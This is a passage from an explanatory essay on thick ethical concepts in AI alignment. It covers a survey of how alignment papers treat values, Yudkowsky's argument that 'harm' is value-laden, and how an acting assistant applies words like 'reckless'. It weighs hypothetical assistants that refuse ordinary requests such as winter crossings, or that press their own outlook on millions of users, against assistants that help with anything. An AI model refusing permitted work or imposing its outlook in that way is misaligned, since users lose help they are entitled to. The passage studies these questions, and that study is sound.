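The two senses of "thick" also complicate a survey of the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and classifies 66% as treating values as thin and only 3% as treating them as thick. It also finds that 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for them, and 91% did not specify whose values they discussed.

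Smart and colleagues took their definition of "thick" from anthropology. For them, a thick treatment describes values within a particular society, while a thin one is "entirely instrumental, evaluative and calculative". So a paper about training a model to be honest, with honesty measured by counting ratings, could be thin in their sense even if honesty is a thick concept in Williams's. The 3% therefore does not measure how often alignment researchers work with thick concepts.

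The figure is also rough, because pairs of annotators agreed on this question only 53% of the time. The researchers selected papers that cited any of four influential ones, all closely connected with training models on human feedback, so the sample was always likely to contain a lot of work on preferences. The sampling does less to explain the finding that most papers never define values, since a paper about aligning AI with values has a reason to define them whichever method it uses.

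### Why is "avoid harm" hard to specify?

A developer can't easily escape these questions by simply telling an AI to avoid harm. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why in *Value-laden*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment and other subjects. He calls a category value-laden if nobody could reliably tell what belongs in it without knowing a lot about what people want and care about.

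His main example is an AI that has to cure cancer without any important side effects. If the cure raises the level of a thyroid hormone by 5%, we probably don't mind. If it raises serotonin by 5% and this changes the patient's moods, we mind a good deal. An AI could predict both changes perfectly and still not know which was important, because that depends on what we care about. "Poison" works similarly, although it sounds like a word from chemistry. Two people who agree about everything vodka does to the body may disagree about whether it is poisonous.

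Yudkowsky thinks we underestimate the problem because we use our own values to sort cases, so "bad side effect" seems like a simple idea. Its boundary would look long and irregular to an AI that knows only how the world works, and a set of examples might miss part of it. Suppose programmers teach an AI which things are persons but never think to include a frozen brain that doctors might one day revive. The brain is more like a rock than a living woman by most physical measures, so the AI may conclude that the brain needs no protection.

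This resembles McDowell's argument that an outsider cannot learn a thick word from neutral descriptions. But Yudkowsky does not need the claim that such words are shapeless, because he thinks a sufficiently long message could describe the boundary in factual terms. He worries that nobody will manage to send it. He also relies on Hume's division between "is" and "ought", which Putnam would have questioned. Yudkowsky thinks people use information from the "ought" side to draw the boundary of "poison", usually without noticing.

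Language models have weakened one part of the argument. What people call harmful is a fact about the world, and models are trained on a vast amount of writing about harm, so a current model does not have to work out from chemistry alone that patients care about their moods. The difficulty remains for new cases and for cases where people disagree. An assistant that tries not to harm the daughter's father still has to decide whether the shame he will feel is a harm or something he ought to feel. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI can identify what people call harmful without avoiding it.

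He suggests avoiding the problem by using a broader and simpler category. An AI could try to minimize all side effects, important or not, and check any that remained with a human. This would work for some tasks, but an assistant would be little help with the daughter's letter if it asked her to approve every effect of every sentence.

### Helping with reckless plans and imposing an outlook

Assistants increasingly act for people as well as advising them, and an assistant that acts cannot always leave the judgment to its user. Suppose the sailor tells an assistant to buy his equipment, choose a departure date and do nothing reckless. The assistant has to apply the word "reckless" many times without asking him.

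If an assistant treats every such judgement as a matter of his values, it will help him do almost anything he is willing to do. It will tell him that the forecast is bad, then confirm the date when he says he doesn't mind. It would also help a site manager who calls it bold to skip a safety inspection. Both men may have the facts right, so an assistant that corrects only facts will have no objection to raise, even if a lifeboat crew or builders will share the risk.

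An assistant that treated thick judgements as plain facts would avoid this, but it would enforce its own outlook. It might refuse to book winter crossings for anyone, or correct a climber who called her route brave. If a woman who had left a strict religious family asked whether a dress was immodest, it might say yes as if reporting its size. A friend with firm opinions does this too, but the woman can also ask other friends. A single widely used assistant would press the same opinions on millions of people, including any mistakes about what is cruel or reckless.

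How much the assistant should leave to the user can reasonably depend on who bears the risk and whether anyone can undo the result. The assistant has a stronger case for refusing to help skip the inspection than for refusing to plan the crossing, because the builders have not agreed to take the risk, and people with very different outlooks agree that a fatal accident is a harm. The daughter's letter also cannot be unsent, and her father has not agreed to receive it. But her readers disagree about which of its effects would harm him, so the assistant has much weaker grounds for overruling her. It does have a good reason to tell her how that one line might sound before she posts the letter.
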